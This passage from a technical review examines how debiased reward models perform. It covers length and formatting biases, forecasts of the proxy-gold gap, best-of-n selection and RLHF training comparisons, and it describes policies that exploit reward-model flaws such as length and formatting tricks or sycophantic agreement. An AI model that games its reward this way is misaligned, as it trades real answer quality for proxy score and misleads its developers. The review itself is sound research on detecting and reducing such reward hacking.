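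Audits worked better, and frequent small penalties beat rare large ones with the same expected penalty. Rare large penalties make training noisier because a few samples dominate each update. But audits require a better judge of quality than the reward model, and a developer who has one could also use it to train a better reward model.

### Forecasting an edit before training

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could predict the effect of editing the proxy before training against it. They took six Qwen policies that had already trained against the Qwen proxy for 600 steps, edited the proxy, and continued training. They then compared the results with forecasts they had fixed in advance.

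The edits changed how much four features affect the proxy's score: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. A feature's effect is the average drop in score when a script deletes it and leaves every other character in place. To change an effect, Wang and colleagues retrained the proxy with extra pairs, each made of a response and a copy without the feature. Each pair's label was a probability, σ(Δ + δ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, Δ is the original proxy's score difference and δ is the intended change in the effect. They also trained a placebo with the same pairs but with δ = 0, which kept the original effects. Any difference from the placebo must therefore come from the changed effects and not from the extra training.

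Eight edited reward models covered different combinations of higher and lower rewards. Adding the placebo made nine reward models for each of six policies, or 54 runs of 200 steps each.

Wang and colleagues compared two forecasts. The first applied the covariance rule to the new score minus the old one, and the second multiplied the measured changes in how much the score rewards each feature by the covariances between features. Both correctly predicted whether each of the four features would become more or less common in all 20 cases where the forecast agreed across the six policies. The covariance rule was better at predicting the size of the changes, explaining 82% of the change in headers, lists and length, compared with 50% for the second forecast.

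Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the shares explained were 84% and 7%. A reward model retrained to favor headers also gave higher scores to the longer responses that contained them. A developer who checks only how a debiased reward model scores the targeted feature will miss side effects of this kind.

In two of the eight cases, response length grew out of control. Both reward models rewarded summaries more and headers less, and by step 200, 48% and 30% of the policies' responses hit the 1,024-token limit, compared with 2% to 3% with the placebo. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude such cases, so the 82% refers to the other six. Including them gives 83% for the covariance rule and 15% for the forecast based on how much the reward model rewards each feature.

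### The ranking reversed

The covariance rule can also forecast the proxy–gold gap. Over steps 20 to 30, its ranking of the six edits nearly matched the actual one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings, −1 opposite ones). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77.

The table gives differences from the placebo, in standard deviations. It omits the figure for resource lists, which appeared in only 3% of the starting policies' responses.

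| Headers | List markers | Summaries | Gap, steps 20–30 | Gap, steps 160–200 | Gold reward, steps 160–200 | Length, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower | higher | lower | −0.03 | +0.23 | −0.22 | +1.54 |
| lower | lower | lower | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.12 | +1.28 |
| higher | higher | lower | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.18 | +2.01 |
| higher | higher | higher | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.81 |
| higher | lower | higher | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.54 |
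| higher | lower | lower | +0.02 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +1.18 |

After 30 steps, the edit in the first row had narrowed the gap most and slightly raised gold reward, so a developer who stopped then would have chosen it. By step 200, it was the worst of the six on both measures.

The edit in the second row is the closest to ordinary debiasing, since it lowers the reward for three formatting features and uses the same kind of data as counterfactual training. Headers became much rarer, as intended, but answers grew longer and gold reward ended lower than with the placebo. If the extra length added nothing, this is harmful bias substitution. Before training, the covariance rule had predicted longer answers, while the forecast based on the reward for each feature had predicted shorter ones.

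Most debiasing is milder than this edit, however. Deleting headers and bold type originally lowered a response's score by 0.17 standard deviations. The edit reduced that drop by 0.67, so the new reward model penalized headers. The edit also widened the range of scores to 1.39 times the placebo's, which under RLOO acts like a higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the runs on three policies with equal spread. The extra length in the edits with the widest spread fell by about half, but the ranking still reversed, as it did under GRPO.

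Replacing the proxy with a better reward model gave more consistent results. Wang and colleagues switched three policies from a reward model trained on 3,000 pairs to ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The gap shrank and gold reward rose every time, and the upgrades ranked in the same order from step 20 to step 200. The best upgrade ended with gold reward 0.27 standard deviations above the control. Formatting and length also increased under all three upgrades, so a developer who tracked only those features would have mistaken the most successful changes for failures.

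### What short tests can miss

None of the upgrades lowered the reward for headers. The policies that moved furthest from the placebo policy were trained with a lower reward for headers, and they cut headers two to three times as much as forecast. A debiased reward model lowers the reward for some feature by design, so a short run may be least reliable for this kind of edit.

The reason for the reversal is still unclear. Wang and colleagues ran a follow-up with a price cut and a price rise of equal size. In all nine comparisons, the policy again moved further after the cut than after the rise, but larger movements did not consistently come with larger drops in gold reward.

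The follow-up showed that an edit can pass a check on the starting policy and still have the opposite effect after training. Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance on policies that had trained for 400 steps against the edited reward model at a KL coefficient of 0.005. That reward model had penalized formatting relative to the placebo on the starting policies' responses, but it favored formatting on the new responses, which were 110 to 170 tokens longer than those from policies trained against the placebo.

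Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the covariance calculation at a checkpoint and tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy. The calculation needs only about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts. The reversal is another reason to report gold reward as a curve.

A repair can also shrink the gap without improving answers, by limiting proxy reward. Wang and colleagues retrospectively applied the forecast to 13 repairs from their earlier experiments, including audits and length penalties. The forecast's ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with the actual changes in the gap, but at only 0.28 to 0.51 with the changes in gold reward.

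### How far to trust the gold model

All of these results depend on the accuracy of the gold models, which may share the proxy's biases. In the second experiment, deleting headers and bold type lowered gold reward by 0.31 standard deviations, nearly twice the drop in proxy reward. The proxy therefore undervalued this formatting relative to the gold models, so a debiasing method that reduces the reward for it is at a disadvantage when judged by gold reward. The formatting may help readers, or the gold models may overrate it too. The experiment has no human ratings to show which is true.

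This can't explain all of the losses, because gold reward also fell in the runs that increased the proxy's reward for headers. But it makes the results of the two edits that decreased that reward hard to interpret. Deleting all formatting at once had the opposite result, lowering proxy reward by 0.49 and gold reward by 0.22, so even the direction of the proxy's error depends on how much formatting the script removes.

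Wang and colleagues checked the gold reward against other models. The two gold models agreed on 91% of pairs, but they belong to the same series, so a flaw in the series' training data could affect both. Two judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of pairs. The gold reward also detected some errors that the proxies missed. It was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower when a policy agreed with a user's wrong answer, which made little difference to the proxies' scores.

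Gold reward models and judges can agree on most pairs and still disagree about whether a repair helps. An ensemble that took the lower of two proxy rewards raised gold reward from 1.67 to 1.78, but the judges' win rate fell from 66.6% to 61.4%. Answers also grew from 424 to 728 tokens, but based on the relationship between length and gold reward in comparable runs, the added length would account for only about 0.03 of the increase in gold reward. Targeted audits left gold reward unchanged and raised the win rate by more than six points. Choosing a repair by gold reward alone would therefore have meant keeping the ensemble and missing the benefit the judges found in the audits.

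## Best-of-n selection with debiased reward models

Best-of-n takes much less compute to test than the simulations above, which needed hundreds of training steps for each comparison. The debiased and the original reward model each choose from the same n responses, so any difference in quality between their choices comes from the reward models. In most published tests of this kind, debiasing improves selection, but many of the gains are small and some debiasing methods make selection worse.

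### Length across prompts and within a prompt

Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, so a correction fitted to data pooled across prompts can target a length pattern that has no effect on selection.

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
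| A | 300 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 500 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 600 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 700 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Across all six responses, the correlation between length and original score is 0.92, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.3 points per 100 words. Within each prompt, however, the correlation is zero, and best-of-3 selects the middle-length response. Subtracting the line from the scores brings the correlation across all six responses to zero but changes the correlation within each prompt to −0.93. Best-of-3 then selects the shortest response for both prompts, so the correction introduces a length bias that selection did not have before.

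The error can also go the other way. If the prompts with long answers tend to get low scores, the line slopes downward, and subtracting it gives longer answers a bonus. Centering the data within each prompt before fitting the line avoids both errors. In this example, the slope would then be zero and the scores would not change.

### Calibrating scores against length

The best-known correction of this pooled kind comes from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They treat a score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on one measurable feature, such as length in characters. They estimate the bias by predicting the score from length alone with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives more weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract this prediction from the score. The method needs no retraining and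 calibrates 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on a single processor.

The calibration relies on the strong assumption that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers in the data really are better, it scores them lower than they deserve.

Huang and colleagues first tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Calibration combined with a fixed length penalty raised the average score by 3.11 points. Calibration alone lowered the scores of five models, by at most about one point. The average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023, but this drop was almost guaranteed because they fitted the calibration to the same responses. A more informative result is that calibration reversed many preferences in reward models with a strong length bias and few in those with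 a weak one.

They also used the calibrated scores to build preference pairs for DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses from the policy, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and about 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, compared with using the original scores. It also reduced the loss of accuracy that DPO caused on eight standard benchmarks.

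Picking the best and worst of five responses is selection within a prompt, so a pooled correction can evidently help there. But both reward models in this experiment came from a group of eight that Huang and colleagues had found to have a severe length bias. When a reward model strongly favors longer responses within prompts, even a badly measured correction may adjust scores in the right direction.

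### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Instead of adjusting scores, Fein and colleagues use a probe, the direction in the reward model's activations that separates long responses from short ones. If h is the final activation vector at the last token of a response and p is this direction scaled to length 1, the corrected activations are

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction, which they set to 1 for length. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score changes by −α(p·h)(w·p). The size of the correction therefore depends on how strongly the direction is present in a response and how much the final layer relies on it. Two responses of equal length can get different corrections.

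For best-of-n on open-ended prompts, they sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. This measures length differences among responses to the same prompt, which is where best-of-n selects. It doesn't hold quality fixed, so the direction may also capture differences in quality between a model's longest and shortest answers.

The probe lowers accuracy only slightly on fixed tests. With a length probe built from math answers, mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior because the loss is statistically below five percentage points, but that margin is generous, since it is about equal to the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

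Their method has a precedent in work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman developed a linear probe for sycophancy in reward models. Lamparth and colleagues classify both probes as the same kind of correction.

Fein and colleagues had little success with their own sycophancy probe. On one set of questions, it lowered a Skywork reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also lowered agreement with correct suggestions, from 35.9% to 16.0%. On math questions, another reward model's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while its agreement with wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful information, so deleting the direction removes that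 information too.

### Five reward models at n = 64

Lamparth and colleagues compared calibration and the length probe under best-of-64 selection. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the paper reporting this comparison and the one that introduced the probe, so this is not an independent test of the probe.

They used five reward models: an older one based on DeBERTa, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and three from the Skywork series. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, generated 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They fitted both corrections on some prompts and tested them on 512 others from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

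On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, calibration raised the average from 0.103 to 0.116, while the probe lowered it to 0.035. In the table, a length-adjusted win rate above 50% means that a judge preferred the responses selected after the correction to those selected before it.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | Calibrated | Probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe |
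|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With calibration, all three Skywork models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones, as in the example with two prompts. Calibration also brought win rates below parity for two of the five reward models. The probe helped on four and hurt on the AllenAI model. Most of these effects are small. Calibration moved no win rate more than two points from parity, and the probe moved only two of the five farther than that.

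The within-prompt correlation also predicts the win rate poorly. Calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest length preference in the table, yet its selections improved slightly. The probe brought the AllenAI model's correlation close to zero, but its selections worsened the most. That model's slight preference for shorter answers may have carried useful information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or other untargeted features here, so the losses could come from either overcorrection or harmful bias substitution.

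On GSM8K, quality is simply the share of selected answers that are correct.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | Calibrated | Probe | Accuracy, original | Calibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
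| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Here calibration made the four newer reward models favor longer answers, so their scores before calibration must have mostly fallen as answers got longer, probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores. The AllenAI model lost 3.6 points of accuracy, or about 29 questions.

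The probe raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models averaged 69.4% with and without the probe, and none changed by more than 0.2 points (one or two questions). These models already had almost no within-prompt length bias on math, so the probe had little to correct.

The comparison may also understate what calibration can do. Lamparth and colleagues left its strength at the default value of 1 for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues designed it to be adjustable. If the correlations change roughly in proportion to the strength, a value between 0.3 and 0.7 would have brought each Skywork model's correlation close to zero on AlpacaEval. But a developer who tuned the strength on RewardBench would probably have raised it instead of lowering it, since the best value there is about 1.4.

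### Training on rewritten answers

Calibration and probes both require a developer to name the bias first. CROME, a method from Google DeepMind, instead trains a reward model to recognize quality, without naming the biases. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary preference data and use Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that make an answer to each question good, such as accuracy or relevance. They then add two kinds of training pairs.

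- **Quality pairs:** The language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse and changes as little else as possible. The better version gets the preferred label.
- **Tie pairs:** Two answers appear under an unrelated question, where neither is any use. A special loss term is lowest when both get the same score.

The tie pairs address a weakness of the quality pairs. An answer rewritten to be clearer may also become longer, so the reward model could learn to reward the extra length. The tie pairs put the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them equal, so length alone should not earn credit. A reward model could satisfy the tie pairs by recognizing irrelevant answers and scoring them all alike, without changing how it treats length in relevant ones. Still, on fixed tests, reward models trained with both kinds of pairs did better than those trained with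 quality pairs alone.

For the best-of-n test, Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-IT to sample responses to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, which cover chat, safety and reasoning. GPT-4 compared the responses CROME selected with those a standard reward model selected.

| n | CROME wins | Standard model wins | Ties | CROME's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
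| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

CROME's lead grows from 14 to 23 percentage points as n increases, apparently because there are fewer ties. Srivastava and colleagues instead take the growing lead as a sign that CROME resists the rare flaws that appear in larger samples, but when GPT-4 had a preference, it chose CROME's response about two-thirds of the time at every n (last column). Ties should become rarer as n grows, because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response out of 32 than out of 4. CROME's share is also steady, at 66% to 67%, against RRM, an earlier method that also trains on answers taken from other prompts.

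CROME is therefore better at every n tested, but the table doesn't show that its advantage per decision grows as n increases. A head-to-head comparison also doesn't show whether the quality of either model's choices eventually falls.

With the same language model, CROME also selected correct answers to GSM8K problems more often than both baselines across the values of n tested. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, its selections complied with harmful requests much less often, and the gap widened as n grew. The refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed similar, which suggests that CROME did not achieve this by favoring refusals in general.

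These are the most favorable best-of-n results for any of the three methods, but debiasing may not explain all of them. The quality pairs give CROME a large amount of supervision from Gemini that the standard reward model lacks, and some of the improvement probably comes from this extra training on quality. The win rates also don't show whether the responses CROME selected drifted in length or confidence.

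### When a larger n makes selection worse

A debiased reward model can rank most responses well and still fail at large n if its errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a study from October 2026, describe the problem with a curve Q(u), the average true quality of responses at score percentile u. The expected quality of the selected response is

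V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The effect of one more sample is

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n responses all score below percentile u and the next one scores above it. A larger n can therefore reduce quality only if Q decreases over some range of u, and at large n only the shape of Q near u = 1 matters.

A flaw confined to the top-scoring 1% of responses can affect at most 4% of selections at n = 4, but up to 47% at n = 64. A test at small n could easily miss it, and so could average pairwise accuracy, since few pairs include these responses.

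Whether Q falls depends on the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues argued that ordinary random error slows the rise in gold reward without reversing it. Gui and colleagues prove that this holds for normally distributed errors that are independent of quality. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, selection at very large n becomes no better than picking at random. Selection can become worse than random when errors are largest for poor responses, even if the errors are normally distributed.

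To find such failures in practice, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks (65 combinations), using public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models and automatic checks of correctness. Their warning sign is a negative "tail excess", the average correctness of the four highest-scoring responses minus the average for all 32. They found it in only six combinations, all on programming. On programming, correctness with one reward model peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, it fell from the first extra sample onward, by a total of 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points.

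They then computed the tail excess on half of the prompts, used it to decide whether to limit n, and measured the benefit on the other half. The tail excess identified very well where a limit would help, with an AUC of 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference is within the margin of error. Limiting n raised correctness by about 9 points in the six combinations with a negative tail excess, but by less than 1 point on average over all 65.

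Gui and colleagues did not compare reward models before and after debiasing, but their test would suit that comparison because it uses the scores only to rank responses, as best-of-n does. The test also requires correctness labels. A warning sign based on the spread of the scores alone had an AUC of just 0.355.

### The limits of selection as a test

Best-of-n applies only limited optimization pressure. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about 3.2 nats at n = 64. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of sampled responses can rule out a decline at an n larger than the number of responses in the set.

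Best-of-n selection can't choose a response that the reference policy never produces, and it seldom finds rare ones. If one response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the highest possible score, the trick turns up among 64 samples for only about 6% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can start from those few cases and make the trick more common with each update. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, for example, a formatting exploit appeared in training but not under best-of-n.

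## Training runs that compare debiased and standard reward models

To test a debiased reward model in training, researchers usually train two copies of one policy, one against the debiased reward model and one against a standard one, and have a judge compare the two policies' answers. Most published comparisons favor the debiased model, some by a wide margin. But two attempts to reproduce one of the best-known methods failed, and some of the largest gains are measured against standard runs that barely improved the policy or apparently made it worse.

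### Discarding the length score

Early debiasing methods scored length separately and discarded that score before training the policy. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) combines a main reward model with a small one meant to capture the effect of length. During reward training, the method multiplies the two models' preference probabilities and rescales them, which in the Bradley-Terry model amounts to adding their scores. The main model then only has to fit what the small model doesn't explain about the annotators' choices, and policy training uses only the main model.

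Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results of training a policy against this "product of experts" with PPO. Counting ties as half, human raters preferred this policy to the standard one in 57.5% of comparisons, GPT-4 in 59.6% and a third, automatic judge in 61.4%. Its answers were also shorter in all six configurations. The figures have no uncertainty estimates, and the test prompts come from the same collection as the training data.

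Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both scores in one reward model, with a quality head r_Q and a length head r_L. The sum r_Q + r_L has to predict the annotators' choices, while an extra loss term,

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

pushes the correlation ρ between quality score and length L toward zero and the correlation between length score and length toward one. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. They trained the reward model on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and used Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.

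On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still tended to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. The accuracies Chen and colleagues report imply that the standard reward model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, compared with 66% for the annotators. The loss term measures correlation across the prompts in a training batch, separately for preferred and rejected answers, so it does not directly compare two answers to one prompt. Post-hoc calibration on pooled data has the same weakness.

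Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies at matched length, which few later studies did. They trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare each with Vicuna-7B on 300 prompts, and plotted the best result at each average length. The best policies trained with ODIN beat the best trained with the standard reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up. This held under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each response's reward with that of the policy's most likely response. Choosing the best runs by their scores on the evaluation prompts partly selects for luck, but this favored the standard reward model, whose results came from a larger search over settings and included runs with length penalties and capped rewards.

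Eight students also compared ODIN's policies with policies trained under a length penalty, at three matched response lengths, and preferred ODIN's at each length. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ODIN's policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than standard policies with responses of equal length. Differences on three other benchmarks were smaller and did not consistently favor either type of policy. These results are good evidence, but only for one policy and one data set.

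### ODIN in other hands

In 2025, Bu and colleagues tested ODIN again with the same starting policy but a different data set, WebGPT, which compares long answers to questions. They also tested balancing the data by length and their own method, ALBM. Like ODIN, ALBM has two heads, but it keeps the length score and multiplies it by a weight that it learns from the prompt, so long answers can still earn credit when they suit the prompt.

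Lamparth and colleagues report results after PPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. The standard policy's answers averaged 261 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting policy.

| Repair | Judge prefers repaired policy | Judge prefers standard policy | Average tokens, repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBM | 37% | 28% | 228 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length balancing | 25% | 45% | 125 |

The more a debiasing method shortened the answers, the worse it did, as one would expect if GPT-4o's judgments favor longer answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because ALBM's answers were shorter than the standard policy's and still won more often. Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step, whereas ODIN's original claim was about policies whose answers were equally long, so a standard policy that wrote 206-token answers might have lost to ODIN.

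The choice of data may matter too. If length explains most of what a reward model can learn from a data set, a quality head trained to ignore length has little left to predict. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which introduced length balancing for reward models, had found little to learn in WebGPT apart from length. After balancing, the reward model's accuracy on that data set dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

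Neither explanation fits the other failed reproduction well. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and trained a policy with PPO. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which adjusts statistically for answer length, was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the standard policy. Unmatched length can hardly explain a loss on this measure. However, ODIN's policy also scored below the 17.0% of the policy before PPO, so the run may have failed.

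The original result probably holds for its own setup, since it covers two algorithms, many runs and human raters. The two later results show that developers can't assume the same benefit with different data or a different model.

### Balanced data

Length balancing is the simplest way to debias the training data, and it has the weakest record. *A Long Way to Go* tested it on three data sets: WebGPT, Stack Exchange answers, and RLCD, which consists of model-written comparisons. A language model compared the resulting PPO policies with standard ones, and Lamparth and colleagues collected the results.

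| Data set | Change in reward-model accuracy | Length–reward correlation, before → after | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | −8.1 points | 0.55 → −0.09 | 57% |
| RLCD | −6.9 points | 0.67 → 0.62 | 44% |
| WebGPT | −8.9 points | 0.72 → −0.13 | not reported |

On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy and quality but barely reduced the reward model's dependence on length, so it can't have overcorrected. It may have removed useful comparisons or led the policy to exploit another feature, but the study tracked no other features that could settle this. The study reports no win rate for WebGPT because it leaves out runs in which the policy failed to raise its reward.

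Balancing worked on Stack Exchange, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and won more comparisons, although the reward model had lost about as much accuracy as on the other data sets. *A Long Way to Go* suggests that these data contain other features that are easy to learn. Balancing may therefore depend on how much signal remains once length stops predicting the label. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since Bu and colleagues measured a drop of only 3.2 points on WebGPT with the same method.

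### Large gains from added training pairs

Some methods add new comparisons instead of removing existing ones. RRM, published in 2025, makes them with answers taken from other prompts. An answer to the prompt should beat an answer to a different one, and two answers that were both written for other prompts should tie. These ties serve the same purpose as CROME's tie pairs.

RRM has one of the largest reported gains. According to Lamparth and colleagues, DPO with the RRM reward model gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for DPO with a standard reward model. The answers were also shorter. The study reports no uncertainty, but AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the sampling error of a win rate is below two points, too small to explain the 19-point difference.

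The size of RRM's gain depends on a weak comparison. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports 48.4% for Gemma-2-9B-it before any further training, and 55.3% and 58.8% after DPO with two standard reward models. Evaluation settings may differ between the studies, but if the figures are roughly comparable, training with the standard reward model in the RRM experiment made the policy much worse, and training with RRM improved it by only about four points.

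RRM also has side effects that vary between implementations. In the original study, the reward model lost 4 points on the reasoning part of RewardBench. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained RRM with a different treatment of ties in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Reasoning accuracy rose by 8.5 points for a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 13.3 for a 2-billion-parameter one, while safety accuracy fell by 8.8 and 14.3 points respectively. They trained no policy, so it is unknown whether a policy optimized against this version would refuse fewer harmful requests.

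Kim and colleagues report a gain of similar size after PPO. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of the answers with the same content but a different length, and other versions with the same length but worse content. They treated the original preference as length-biased when most changes in length reversed a reward model's choice, which happened in 47% of the comparisons. They then took the pairs that had reversed the model's choice, labeled the original loser as the winner, and added them to the training data.

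The new labels therefore depend on how a reward model scores rewritten answers, not on annotators. If shortening an answer removed something useful, the reversed label would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to filter out rewrites that had changed the content, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how well that classifier detects such changes.

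The next table compares three reward models and the policies trained against them. The second column gives average accuracy on RewardBench, and the third gives accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which users preferred a clearly shorter answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | – | – | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
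| Standard | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, rebuilt | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Kim and colleagues' | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The length-controlled win rate almost doubled, but the plain win rate rose by only about four points. Much of the larger increase reflects answers of similar quality at half the length, which may be what a developer wants.

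On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, none of the three reward models does better than chance on average. The standard one varies by category, scoring 72% on chat and 33% on safety. The rebuilt ODIN and Kim and colleagues' reward model both score close to 50% in every category, yet PPO produced the worst policy with ODIN and the best with Kim and colleagues' model. A reward model that is right about half the time when the shorter answer is better may be ignoring length, or its scores may carry little information about those pairs. Kim and colleagues' reward model must have carried useful information about the answers that the policy wrote during PPO, but neither test detected it.

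Some of the benefit may come from additional training rather than debiasing, because the repaired reward model was trained on about 412,000 pairs that the standard one was not. *REWARDEXPLAINER* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three reward models on pairs designed to remove biases and, as a control, on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. On a benchmark of responses meant to exploit a reward model, the ordinary pairs produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. A similar control in Kim and colleagues' experiment would separate the effect of the rewrites from that of more data.

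### Penalizing or modeling the bias

Causal reward models leave the data alone and add a penalty to the training loss. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) bases its penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If a and b are values that the reward model computes for responses from two groups, such as short and long ones, the squared distance is

E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

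where a′ and b′ are further draws from the same groups and k measures how similar two values are. The distance is zero when both groups have the same distribution. This is weaker than what a developer wants, because the distributions can match even if lengthening any single response would change its score. Like calibration, the penalty can also remove real differences in quality between short and long responses.

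*Beyond Reward Hacking* tests length bias across many PPO runs with different penalty strengths and training settings. Both versions of its debiasing method outperformed a standard reward model with an explicit length penalty. This comparison is more informative than most because it covers a range of settings rather than one chosen run.

The results for concept bias, a learned link between a topic and a sentiment, are mixed. On restaurant and film reviews, one version of the penalty reduced this bias and raised the policy's accuracy at judging sentiment. The other version, which applies the penalty within subgroups of the data, lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points. Lamparth and colleagues point out that some standard policies scored below 50% and that the study gives no figure for the policy before PPO. The loss may therefore come from a failed run, and the gains are hard to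 interpret for the same reasons.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents FiMi-RM, a method that first learns how the score changes with length, then uses the fitted curve to remove that dependence from the reward model. The curve is nonlinear, so a fixed penalty per token would correct too much at some lengths and too little at others.

FiMi-RM has been tested with more kinds of optimization than any other method here. Lamparth and colleagues count seven settings across best-of-n, DPO, GRPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. In all seven, the length-controlled win rate rose and answers became shorter, while the reward model's accuracy changed by less than a point. After DPO, scores also rose on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions.

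The gains are unlikely to come only from a change in reward scale, because they appear across very different algorithms, including best-of-n, which ignores scale. IFEval checks answers with simple programs, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain there. The FiMi-RM results lack error estimates and measurements of features the method doesn't target, but they are the broadest favorable results for a method that corrects length bias.

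### Edits to a finished reward model

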